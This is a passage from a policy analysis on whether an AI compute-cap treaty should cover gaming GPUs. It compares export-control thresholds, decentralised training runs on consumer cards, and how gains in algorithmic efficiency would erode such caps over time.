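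Density is a poor way to tell graphics cards from AI chips, because any chip from a modern factory packs a lot of computing into a small area. The RTX 5070, a mid-range gaming card that launched at $549, has a chip of 263 square millimetres. NVIDIA advertises 988 trillion operations a second for it, which gives a TPP of 1,976 and a density of 7.5. That is high enough for the strictest category, and only the exemption for chips not meant for data centres keeps the card out. A treaty that copied the density test without the exemption would control a large share of new gaming PCs.

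Chipmakers can design around a density limit by using more silicon than the job requires, though this is expensive. It worked for NVIDIA's H20, a data-centre chip for China cut down from the H100. The H20's TPP of 2,368 and density of 2.9 are just below two of the 2023 rule's thresholds, a TPP of 2,400 and a density of 3.2.

### Memory

The H20 also showed that TPP leaves out memory size and speed. The chip was supposed to be weaker than the H100, and its TPP is only 15% as high, but its memory is both larger, at 96 GB, and faster, at 4,000 GB/s. The H20 could therefore generate text for a single user faster than the H100.

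In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it would need a licence to sell the H20, or any chip with similar memory or link speeds, to China. Intel told Chinese customers that the threshold for memory speed was 1,400 GB/s. Such a limit can also affect gaming cards, which need fast memory to draw high-resolution images. The RTX 5090D's memory runs at 1,792 GB/s. In August NVIDIA released the RTX 5090D V2, which does AI arithmetic as fast as the original but has 24 GB of memory instead of 32 and a memory speed of 1,344 GB/s.

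A limit on memory speed could distinguish most gaming cards from AI chips if it were high enough, but the two kinds of chip differ much less in memory speed than in arithmetic speed. Negotiators would also have to specify which memory the limit covers, which MIRI's wording leaves unclear. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) counts all of a chip's working memory, naming both the stacked memory on data-centre chips and the GDDR memory on graphics cards.

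Memory size is easier to check than speed, but a memory limit also catches some computers that are slow at AI, such as the 512 GB Mac Studio. People can also add memory after the sale, so a card that met the limit when it was sold can later exceed it. IAPS cites news reports that Chinese workshops recondition gaming cards for AI, in some cases by fitting bigger memory chips. Reporters for GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) met independent repairers in China who salvage parts from dead circuit boards and modify banned GPUs by hand. A manufacturer that complies by fitting less memory also makes the card worse for gamers, because games keep their textures in the same memory.

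### Price

A price limit might be the simplest rule, but a chip's price can change while its hardware stays the same. When IAPS compared the two markets, high-end consumer GPUs cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre ones. But a $5,000 limit would have reclassified the RTX 5090 from a gaming card to an AI chip as its price rose. Old AI chips can fall below the limit as they get cheaper, and hobbyists now buy data-centre cards from 2017 for a few hundred dollars. A manufacturer could also avoid the limit by selling the hardware cheaply and charging for the software.

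American export law has an exception for low-value shipments, which covers some encryption components worth up to $500. The Bureau of Industry and Security withheld it from encryption products that also meet the AI-chip thresholds. This makes sense because a cheap chip fast enough to meet those thresholds is a bigger problem than an expensive one.

### The maker's stated purpose

The remaining test is whether the maker "designed or marketed" the chip for data centres. This test can separate products that are almost identical inside. NVIDIA's L40, a data-centre card, uses the same chip design as the RTX 4090D, a gaming card. The 2023 rule controls the L40 and exempts the RTX 4090D, even though the L40 has a lower TPP (about 2,900, compared with 4,708).

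This test is the best one for gamers because it protects nearly every gaming card below 4,800, however efficient the chip is. But buyers can ignore the maker's intentions. IAPS judged that Chinese organisations were probably already using American consumer GPUs for small and medium-sized AI jobs. NVIDIA's driver licence forbids using its consumer cards in data centres, but this helps only if NVIDIA finds out about violations and can act on them.

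IAPS nevertheless advised the US government to keep the distinction for now. It wanted a technical definition in the long run, but it thought chip designers would find ways around any precise one, and it knew of no proposal good enough to replace the existing test. In the meantime, officials could refuse the export exception for any gaming card that turned out to be very good at large AI jobs, and manufacturers could make their two product lines more distinct.

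Later history supports that caution. Within about two and a half years, NVIDIA released the A800 to meet a limit on interconnect speed, the H20 to meet a limit on performance density, and the RTX 5090D to meet a limit on total processing performance (TPP). It has been less able to exploit the purpose test, perhaps because it earns far more from data centres than from games and cannot plausibly deny it.

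The test would work less well for a cap on ownership than for export controls. An exporter is usually a company with customers, brochures and a reputation, and officials can question it before the goods leave. Under a treaty, an AI laboratory could buy 5,000 gaming cards from ordinary shops, and every one would still be a product that NVIDIA designed for games. MIRI's clause on repurposed hardware is meant to prevent this. It would work better with a threshold for total computing power, so that the maker's purpose exempted a few gaming cards but not a warehouse full of them.

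### The January 2026 rule

In January 2026 the US government made it easier to sell some AI chips to China. Exporters still need a licence, but if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, officials now consider the application case by case instead of presuming they will refuse it. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The thresholds are slightly above the MI325X's TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s.

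A chip must be below both limits. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, a critique for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire joins them with "or", which would allow a very fast chip with slow memory. McGuire also calculates that the rule permits chips 13 times more powerful than before, which is the ratio of 21,000 to 1,600, the lowest TPP threshold in the 2023 rule. The increase is a little more than fourfold when measured from 4,800, the TPP at which gaming cards come under control.

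The thresholds come with several conditions:

- The chip must already be on sale in the United States.
- Exports of each product to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers, measured in total TPP.
- The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or divert factory capacity from American users.
- The Chinese customer must screen its own users, including those who rent the chips remotely.
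- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment.

The laboratory test is the most useful of these for anyone writing a compute cap. Without it, a chip's TPP comes from the manufacturer's data sheet, which is misleading if the chip has a throttle that someone can remove. The laboratory checks the chip's TPP, memory speed, links and built-in memory against the application. It must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale. Sampling each shipment is practical for expensive chips from a few exporters but would be harder for gaming cards from dozens of brands.

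Critics doubt that the other conditions will work. McGuire argues that the government could almost never prove that an exporter knew a certificate was false. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) calls the safeguards almost entirely unenforceable, partly because a Chinese buyer can easily pass the chips on. It estimates that the half-of-sales limit would still let China buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, and points out that the government can change the rule or approve exports above the thresholds at any time.

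The January rule does little to separate gaming cards from AI chips. An RTX 5090 reaches less than a third of either threshold, so as the rule is worded, exporters could send it to China by the new route. They would still have to promise that the export would not disrupt any American order, while American gamers are paying more than three times the card's launch price.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

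A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the export controls by renting chips in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. This equals about 760 H100s or 1,790 RTX 5090s.

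The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exclusion for many American-owned buyers. RTX 5090s are in the same control category as AI chips, so a company that ships them to a shop in São Paulo now has to determine whether an exception applies.

Chip factories face a stricter version of the purpose test. When a designer is not on the government's approved or authorised list, the factory must presume that an advanced chip is an AI chip meant for data centres. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule leaves fewer ways to rebut this presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is headquartered. NVIDIA can say that a GeForce card is for games, but a little-known foreign firm may have to prove that its new graphics chip is.

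Prosecutors think gaming cards are still reaching China illegally. Connor (2026), in *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA*, reports that they accuse a Californian technology executive of using false paperwork to smuggle more than $300 million worth of NVIDIA servers. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, found in November that legal supplies were also running short, both of cards that comply with the rules and of chips for rent abroad.

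These export rules have begun to affect buyers who don't intend to export anything. In October the American chain Micro Center started asking RTX 5090 buyers for identification and a declaration that they would not export the card. Federal guidance encourages sellers to watch for smuggling, but according to TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026), no federal rule appears to require the declaration. A retailer worried about breaking the law may check more customers than the law requires, and shops would have the same incentive under a compute cap.

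### How many gaming cards equal 16 H100s

The choice of measure changes how many cards a person could keep under MIRI's draft. The table shows how many RTX 5090s match 16 H100s, rounded up to a whole card. The RTX 5090 price is the lowest listing in November 2026, and the H100 price is the 2025 estimate.

| Measure | RTX 5090 | H100 | Cards equal to 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory speed | 1,792 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | 30 |
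| TPP | 6,704 | 15,840 | 38 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB | 40 |
| 16-bit speed | 209.5 trillion FLOP/s | 990 trillion FLOP/s | 76 |
| Price | $6,599 | about $31,000 | 76 |

The two measures of arithmetic speed differ by a factor of two, and MIRI's draft uses both. It defines an H100-equivalent as 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits "or" a TPP of 15,840, but doesn't specify which precision to use when calculating a chip's TPP. The choice makes no difference for an H100, but it changes the number of RTX 5090s allowed under the capacity limit from 75 to 37. If negotiators followed the American practice of using the highest TPP, 38 cards would exceed the limit, and the separate memory limit would no longer matter for the RTX 5090. Few households would be affected, but a small rendering company might have to sell half its equipment or register it.

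The annex would also need a minimum TPP for each chip, so that office laptops don't count. Copying the American threshold of 4,800, the obvious choice, would exempt every gaming card except the very best. It would also exempt the RTX 5090D in any quantity, and a hundred of those have the TPP of 30 H100s. Someone could match the TPP of 16 H100s with 53 cards just below 4,800, none of which would count under the treaty.

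A minimum TPP of 1,000 would work better. The NPU in a Copilot+ laptop has a TPP of about 320, so these laptops would be exempt, and it would take at least 254 exempt chips to match 16 H100s. Mid-range and high-end gaming cards would count towards the total, but someone with one or two of them at home would remain far below the equivalent of 16 H100s.

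## Training one model on many consumer machines

Exempting home computers from a cap is safe only if people cannot link them over the internet to train a model the cap is meant to prevent. The newsletter Import AI (2025) observed that much AI policy relies on the idea that only a few organisations can gather enough computing power to train powerful systems. If thousands of strangers could train such systems together on gaming cards, a cap on AI chips alone would fail, and governments would have to regulate consumer hardware as well.

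*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one organisation spreads a job over several sites, from decentralised training, in which many independent parties contribute machines. OpenAI used distributed training for GPT-4.5, running it across several sites it chose. A cap on AI chips would cover a run like that regardless of the number of sites, since they all contain AI chips. Home machines are relevant because independent owners can contribute them to decentralised training.

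### How machines share a training run

In the simplest method, called data parallelism, every machine holds a full copy of the model, and the run repeats four steps:

1. Each machine takes a different batch of training text.
2. It runs the text through its copy and calculates an update, a small adjustment to every weight.
3. The machines exchange their updates and average them.
4. Each machine applies the average, so all the copies match again.

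The exchange is the bottleneck. An update contains one number per weight, so for a model with 10 billion weights at 16 bits it takes up 20 GB. Sending that over a 100 Mbit/s line takes

20 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits ÷ (100 × 10⁶ bits/s) = 1,600 seconds,

or about 27 minutes. Two H100s joined by NVLink can pass the same data in a few hundredths of a second. A run of this size might need 60,000 updates, so the home machines would spend three years on transfers alone.

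Larger models would take much longer to train this way. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. At 60 Mbit/s, a typical home upload speed, each update would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

### Sending less, and less often

In DiLoCo, a method Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each machine trains alone for many batches and then shares only the total change to its weights, rather than exchanging updates after every batch. According to Epoch AI, the machines can work through as many as 500 batches between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. In the example above, that would cut the number of exchanges from 60,000 to 120 and the transfer time from three years to 53 hours.

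They can also send smaller updates. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run that cut its updates to less than 1% of their full size. The software divided each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. It rounded each of these to 2 bits and used another 12 bits to record its position. A full block would have taken 32 bits per number, so the saving was

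(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146 times.

Each machine kept a record of what it had left out and added it to the next update, so small changes got through eventually. This method would shrink the 20 GB update to about 270 MB, which a 100 Mbit/s line can carry in 22 seconds.

Covenant-72B's participants computed for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging results. INTELLECT-1, an earlier run, spent more than eight minutes on an exchange after every 38 minutes of computing, although its model had only a seventh as many weights.

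Slow connections therefore hinder training but no longer rule it out. Averaging many separately trained copies of a model is also less efficient than training one, and the waste grows with the number of copies. Epoch AI calculates that going from one copy to eight wastes about a third of the computation. If the waste kept growing at the same rate, matching a data centre's result would take six times as much computation with 10,000 copies and about 15 times as much with a million, though nobody has tested either number.

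### Models too big for one card

Data parallelism requires every participant's machine to hold the whole model in memory, and training a model takes far more memory than running it. Besides the weights, the machine has to store the update, running averages that smooth it, and usually a more precise copy of the weights. A common rule of thumb is that all of this takes 16 bytes per weight. At that rate, an RTX 5090 with 32 GB can train a model with about 2 billion weights, and training one copy of DeepSeek-V3 would fill the memory of 336 of these cards.

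Training Covenant-72B's 72 billion weights would take about 1.15 terabytes of memory. This helps explain why each participant had to supply at least eight B200s, NVIDIA data-centre chips with roughly 180 GB each, which ruled out anyone with only a gaming PC.

The alternative is to split the model. A language model is a stack of layers, and Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* puts one layer of a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model at about 2 GB. Even if training took eight times as much memory, a layer would fit on a 24 GB gaming card. Each machine holds a few layers, does its part of the calculation and passes the intermediate result to the next machine. The corrections then travel back along the chain.

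Splitting solves the memory problem but makes the machines communicate constantly, because every piece of text has to travel down the whole chain. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, give figures for a model that their company, Pluralis, trained in this way. For each 4,096-token piece of text, a machine would have to pass on

4,096 tokens × 5,120 numbers × 32 bits ≈ 671 million bits.

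At 200 Mbit/s this takes more than three seconds, while a typical contributor's card finished its calculation in about 0.28 seconds. Without compression, the cards would have been idle more than 90% of the time.

Pluralis got around this by changing the model's design. Everything a layer adds to the intermediate result must lie along a limited set of directions, which all the machines know in advance. The sender transmits only the amount along each direction, about a hundredth of the data, and the receiver reconstructs the full result exactly. This restriction makes the model less flexible, leaving it with 8.6 billion adjustable weights instead of about 12 billion.

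A chain of machines also runs only as fast as its slowest machine, and it breaks if a machine leaves and no other holds the same layers. Pluralis therefore had about 15 machines working on each middle section of the model. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data that passes between machines but quadruples the arithmetic, so training a wider model involves proportionally less waiting for data. Memory still constrains anyone using small cards.

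### The largest runs so far

Pluralis-8B, the model in *Agora*, is the best evidence on consumer cards. Pluralis trained it over 40 days in May and June 2026 and let anyone with suitable hardware apply to join. 330 contributors' machines took part, about 60 at a time, and machines left the run 607 times. The run processed 500 billion tokens and used 3.08 × 10²² FLOP. Avraham and colleagues report that it processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s training a similar model, and that the volunteers' model learned almost as well as one trained with the same compression on a dedicated cluster.

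However, the contributors' machines were more powerful than ordinary home computers. Of these machines, 55% had an RTX 4090 or 5090, and the rest had workstation cards or a data-centre card called the L40S. Contributors needed at least 24 GB of accelerator memory and 80 GB of ordinary memory. The median machine had 504 GB of ordinary memory, about 16 times as much as a typical gaming PC, so many of the machines were probably servers. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* confirms that its runs combine GPUs in people's homes with machines from cloud companies and small rental firms. Pluralis itself ran the first and last sections of the model, which accounted for 30% of the computing power.

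The whole pool, including Pluralis's own machines, had the peak speed of about 40 H100s, or 190 RTX 5090s. If gaming cards count as AI chips, MIRI's draft would treat the pool as a covered cluster, because the machines worked together on one job. The run would also have needed approval, because it used three times the 10²² FLOP threshold.

The table compares Pluralis-8B with other decentralised runs. The totals for Covenant-72B and Pluralis-13B assume six FLOP per weight per token. The last column compares each run with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which MIRI's critic used as the figure for the largest training runs.

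| Run | Hardware | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Share of 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | up to 112 H100s | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 0.01% |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | about 17 groups of at least 8 B200s | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 0.1% |
| Pluralis-8B (June 2026) | mostly consumer and workstation cards | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 0.006% |
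| Pluralis-13B (September 2026) | home, cloud and rented GPUs | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | 0.001% |

Covenant-72B did about as well on standard tests as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. It was trained on data-centre chips, with 15 times as much computation as Pluralis-8B. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* describes a run with more weights, around 100 billion, but lists "consumer-class peers" as something to try eventually. The records are therefore better evidence of how well data centres can cooperate over the internet than of what gamers could do.

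One project avoided the exchange of updates almost entirely by turning training into a contest. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I* describes a 10-billion-weight model that competitors improved over 70 days in the summer of 2026. Each competitor downloaded the current best version, trained it alone and submitted the result, which replaced that version if it was clearly better. Only 203 of 2,163 attempts succeeded, so most of the work did not directly improve the model. Every competitor also needed hardware that could train the whole model.

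### Whether volunteers could reach the frontier

Epoch AI thinks that decentralised training at frontier scale is technically feasible but that nobody is likely to assemble enough hardware for it this decade. In December 2025 the largest active network it found ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. Decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while frontier runs were growing fivefold. If both rates continued, decentralised training would catch up in five and a half years.

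More recent growth looks slower. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 had about 15 months earlier. That is roughly fivefold growth per year, no faster than at the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they don't suggest that the gap is closing.

Epoch AI uses two older networks to estimate how large a decentralised training network could get. Folding@home, whose volunteers simulate proteins on their own computers, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that speed it could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. Bitcoin miners own about $30 billion worth of equipment, which is useless for training AI, but the same money could buy a data centre capable of a 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP training run.

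Epoch AI concludes from these examples that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. The upper figure depends on paying people, as Bitcoin does. Pluralis, which wants decentralised training to succeed, also distinguishes between paid and volunteer computing, and notes that volunteer computing at its peak was tiny compared with what a single technology company buys in a year. The lower figure may also be too high, because Folding@home's computers could work on separate simulations without constantly exchanging results.

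Pluralis-8B allows a rough estimate of how many gaming cards a frontier run would take. Its pool did the equivalent of about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per RTX 5090 per day. To complete 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at that rate would take

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100 × 4.06 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 1.2 million cards.

This is optimistic, because it assumes that a network more than 6,000 times larger would be just as efficient. If the sixfold loss that Epoch AI projects for 10,000 copies applied in full, the number would be above 7 million. Every owner would need a fast connection and would have to leave their cards running day and night for more than three months. A club of a few hundred hobbyists would be far too small to do this.

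Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, or hundreds of millions of devices. Alexander reports this estimate in Astral Codex Ten without giving the calculation. It is compatible with a figure of a few million gaming cards, because most phones and laptops have a tiny fraction of an RTX 5090's speed and memory. But it makes the task sound harder than it would be for someone who could choose the machines. Alexander adds that the Chinese government might just manage to enlist that many devices but could not do it secretly. Plan A therefore keeps its limits on consumer hardware in reserve.

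Whether a cap should cover networks of home machines depends on how much computation is dangerous. If a network as fast as Folding@home at its peak used its hardware as efficiently as Pluralis-8B did, it would take about three weeks to pass MIRI's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP and 58 years to reach Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁷. There is therefore good reason to cover such networks if MIRI is right about the danger, but very little if Aguirre's ceiling is low enough.

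### What a government could gather

A government would not have to depend on home internet connections. It could buy gaming cards, put them in one place and connect them properly. IAPS simulated this for China up to 2035, in a study written before GPT-5 came out. It combined the simulations with a review of the technical literature and interviews with experts in distributed computing, and it considered three scenarios:

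- **Baseline:** Chinese buyers import cards legally and try not to provoke tighter controls.
- **Massive investment:** They spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS considers this implausible and treats it as an upper bound.
- **Improved enforcement:** They have less access to legal supplies and must smuggle some of the cards.

IAPS found that a well-funded buyer could gather hundreds of thousands of cards over ten years, or even millions, and that better policy and enforcement could cut the number to about a third. Such a stockpile would be enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly. Within five years it could train a model with as much computation as IAPS expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5. IAPS thinks good engineers could overcome the practical obstacles, which include driver software, the shape of the cards and the lack of manufacturer support.

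The stockpile would still fall behind the frontier, partly because the gap in training speed between gaming cards and data-centre GPUs is growing. IAPS forecast that it would widen from threefold in 2025 to fivefold in 2035, so a million gaming cards would match about 330,000 data-centre GPUs of their own generation in 2025 but only 200,000 in 2035. IAPS also expected the stockpile to provide at most about a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips, which suggests that a country with a healthy chip industry would have little reason to build one.

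IAPS calculated that gaming cards offered three to six times as much theoretical performance for the money, but the RTX 5090 has since lost that advantage as its price has risen. A million RTX 5090s would cost at least $6.6 billion at November's lowest price and draw 575 megawatts at full power. A large state could afford this, and it might be worthwhile if a treaty had cut off the supply of AI chips.

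A limit on what one household may own would not prevent such a stockpile, which is another reason to count the total computing power in a building, including gaming cards.

### Adapting a finished model

Home machines are much better suited to improving an existing model than to training a new one. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which only requires running the model. Each machine can do this alone and send back a small amount of text.

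Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* notes that generating attempts often takes more than 90% of the time in such runs. Pluralis used Macs for that part and a data-centre GPU to adjust the weights. Another company, Prime Intellect, coordinated more than 800 machines to improve an existing 32-billion-weight model in its INTELLECT-2 run. According to Epoch AI, the machines generating attempts used four times as much computing power as those doing the training.

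Ordinary further training has also become easier to split among machines connected over the internet. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) describes a method for adapting downloadable models on consumer GPUs connected at a few hundred Mbit/s. The method matched the quality of uncompressed training and ran more than 40 times as fast.

These projects start with a model that someone else has already trained, so the result can be far more capable than one the participants could train from scratch. MIRI's draft addresses this with a separate ban on post-training at 10²³ FLOP. A network the size of Pluralis-8B's would reach that limit in about four months, but would take more than three and a half years to reach the limit on new training.

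## How more efficient algorithms push the limits down

The amount of computation needed to train an AI system of a given ability falls every year, because researchers find better methods and better training data. The training times given so far don't include this effect. A cap fixed at 10²⁴ FLOP would allow more capable models each year, so governments that wanted to keep blocking the same models would have to keep lowering it. If they lowered it far enough, it would cover training runs that an ordinary gaming PC could do.

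### From a data centre to one graphics card

Suppose that training becomes k times more efficient each year. After t years, a capability that takes C₀ FLOP today will take

C₀ ÷ kᵗ.

One RTX 5090 does about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. A capability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP, the level of MIRI's training ban, therefore takes about 380 card-years today. It will take one card-year when kᵗ = 380, so t = ln 380 ÷ ln k. At a threefold yearly gain,

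t = 5.94 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 5.4 years.

If efficiency improves by only 30% a year (k = 1.3),

t = 5.94 ÷ 0.262 ≈ 23 years.

The table shows how many years would pass, at several rates, before the hardware could match each run in one year of computing. The last column uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure MIRI's critic gave for the largest training runs.

| Yearly gain | 10²⁴ FLOP, on 16 H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP, on one RTX 5090 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on one RTX 5090 |
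|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 6.1 | 23 | 46 |
| 2.1× | 2.2 | 8.0 | 16 |
| 3× | 1.5 | 5.4 | 11 |
| 10× | 0.7 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| 60× | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

The run in the last column is 500 times the size of the other, but if algorithms become three times more efficient each year, it comes within reach of the gaming card less than six years after the smaller run does.

These figures cover only arithmetic. An RTX 5090 has enough memory to train about 2 billion weights, so its owner would have to fit the capability into a model of that size, trained on roughly 200 billion tokens. But cards also improve, and if each year's card were 30% faster for the same price, the 5.4 years would shrink to 4.4.

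To keep a capability out of reach, a compute cap has to fall as fast as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²² in a little over four years. MIRI's hardware limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. After four years it would be a fifth of an H100, slightly less than one RTX 5090, so a limit that affects hardly any individuals today would apply to everyone with a top gaming card.

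### How fast training improves

Researchers compare training methods by their compute-equivalent gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that a new method has a gain of 3 if the old method needs three times as much computation to reach the same performance.

Most estimates of the yearly gain come from records of existing models. One approach picks a level of ability and follows the smallest amount of computation that any model has needed to reach it. Another fits a statistical model to ability, computation and release date. The results vary a great deal:

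- *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a 2025 paper, estimates about 3.5× a year.
- Epoch AI estimates about 6×, using an index that combines many tests.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches the figure in its title by giving more weight to some levels of ability than to others. The median across the levels is 16×.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviews this research and gives a best guess that algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. Developers often don't disclose how much computation they used, and a few unusual models can distort a trend. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the computation, which would be a gain of 5¹², or 244 million times, if it continued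 for a year. An earlier statistical model of Ho's assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time, and a critic calculated that this might have made progress look up to nine times too fast.

Designers of a cap need to know how quickly a small developer could match abilities that others have already reached. Part of the measured gain comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and used 3% of the computation. Ho notes that distillation does not produce abilities beyond those of the best existing model. If a treaty stopped the training of larger models, small developers could keep learning from those already released, but they would eventually have no better models to learn from. The highest measured rates therefore probably overstate how fast developers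 would reach new abilities under a cap.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues for a much lower rate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, and that better data accounts for much of the rest. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, but he checks his account against a real case. Nanochat, a small model by the programmer Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat cost $73, a 600-fold saving in seven years. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

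| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better data | 8 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithm | 5 |
| Software tuned to the chips | 2.5 |

Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, the saving is a hundredfold, or just under twofold a year. Training nanochat took three hours on eight H100s, equivalent to about five days on one RTX 5090. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of the full GPT-2 because it feared misuse.

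Byrnes's estimate of a 30% efficiency gain per year is too low for setting a cap, because a hobbyist can use better data as easily as a better algorithm. A twofold or threefold gain per year is a more sensible minimum, and a cautious government would plan for more.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The formula C₀ ÷ kᵗ assumes that a better method helps small and large training runs equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Then they trained small language models with and without the main inventions of the period to measure how much computation each one saved.

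Small-scale experiments could explain a gain of less than 100-fold, even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements the experiments had not covered. The savings also overlapped, so the improvements together delivered only a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older design for language models, with the transformer, which nearly all current ones use. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The second large gain came in 2022, when developers learned to divide computation better between more weights and more training text, which also mattered more in larger runs.

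Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023. At that size, the total gain is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1× a year, and the two inventions that depend on scale account for 88% of it in logarithmic terms. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithmic progress over a decade might be only 20-fold, less than hardware improved in that time.

The owner of an RTX 5090 can already use most of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues found. The card does 10¹⁶ FLOP in about two minutes, and in a year it does a fifth of the computation at which they found that gain. Their result is therefore less reassuring for gamers than it sounds, even though it suggests that data centres receive most of the benefit. If algorithms became 2.1× more efficient each year, a capability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP would reach the card in eight years instead of 5.4.

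The finding would protect a cap better if future inventions paid off only in much larger runs, say above 10²⁵ FLOP. Someone with a gaming card would then gain almost nothing from reading about new methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this, in which better algorithms raise AI's abilities only if developers have enough computation to take advantage of them. The paper treats the bias towards large scale as conclusively shown.

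That claim is too strong. Ho points out that the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so the conclusion about large models depends on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out better data, which may help small models as much as large ones. And two inventions are a small sample for predicting the next one.

A cap could also slow the improvement in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on computation would make some methods harder to discover, because researchers can't see how good they are until they try them at scale. In the theoretical model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth of computation halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The paper assumes that past relationships between the two will continue, but a laboratory that could no longer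 buy chips might put more effort into efficiency than it does now.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that if AI systems took over AI research, software might improve so fast that measures based on computing power would soon be outdated for the leading developers. A treaty that let existing models keep doing research would have to account for this possibility.

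### How far home computers trail the frontier

Home users can run models with new abilities long before they could train them. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best models able to run on one RTX 5090 matched the best models overall from 6 to 12 months earlier. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, LG's EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. Epoch AI cautions that the lag in practice may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests.

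That is still the newest figure for a single gaming card on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, which runs to the end of October 2026. More recent figures cover downloadable models of any size, many of them far too large for a gaming PC. Epoch AI reported in May that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. In October it found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests indicate.

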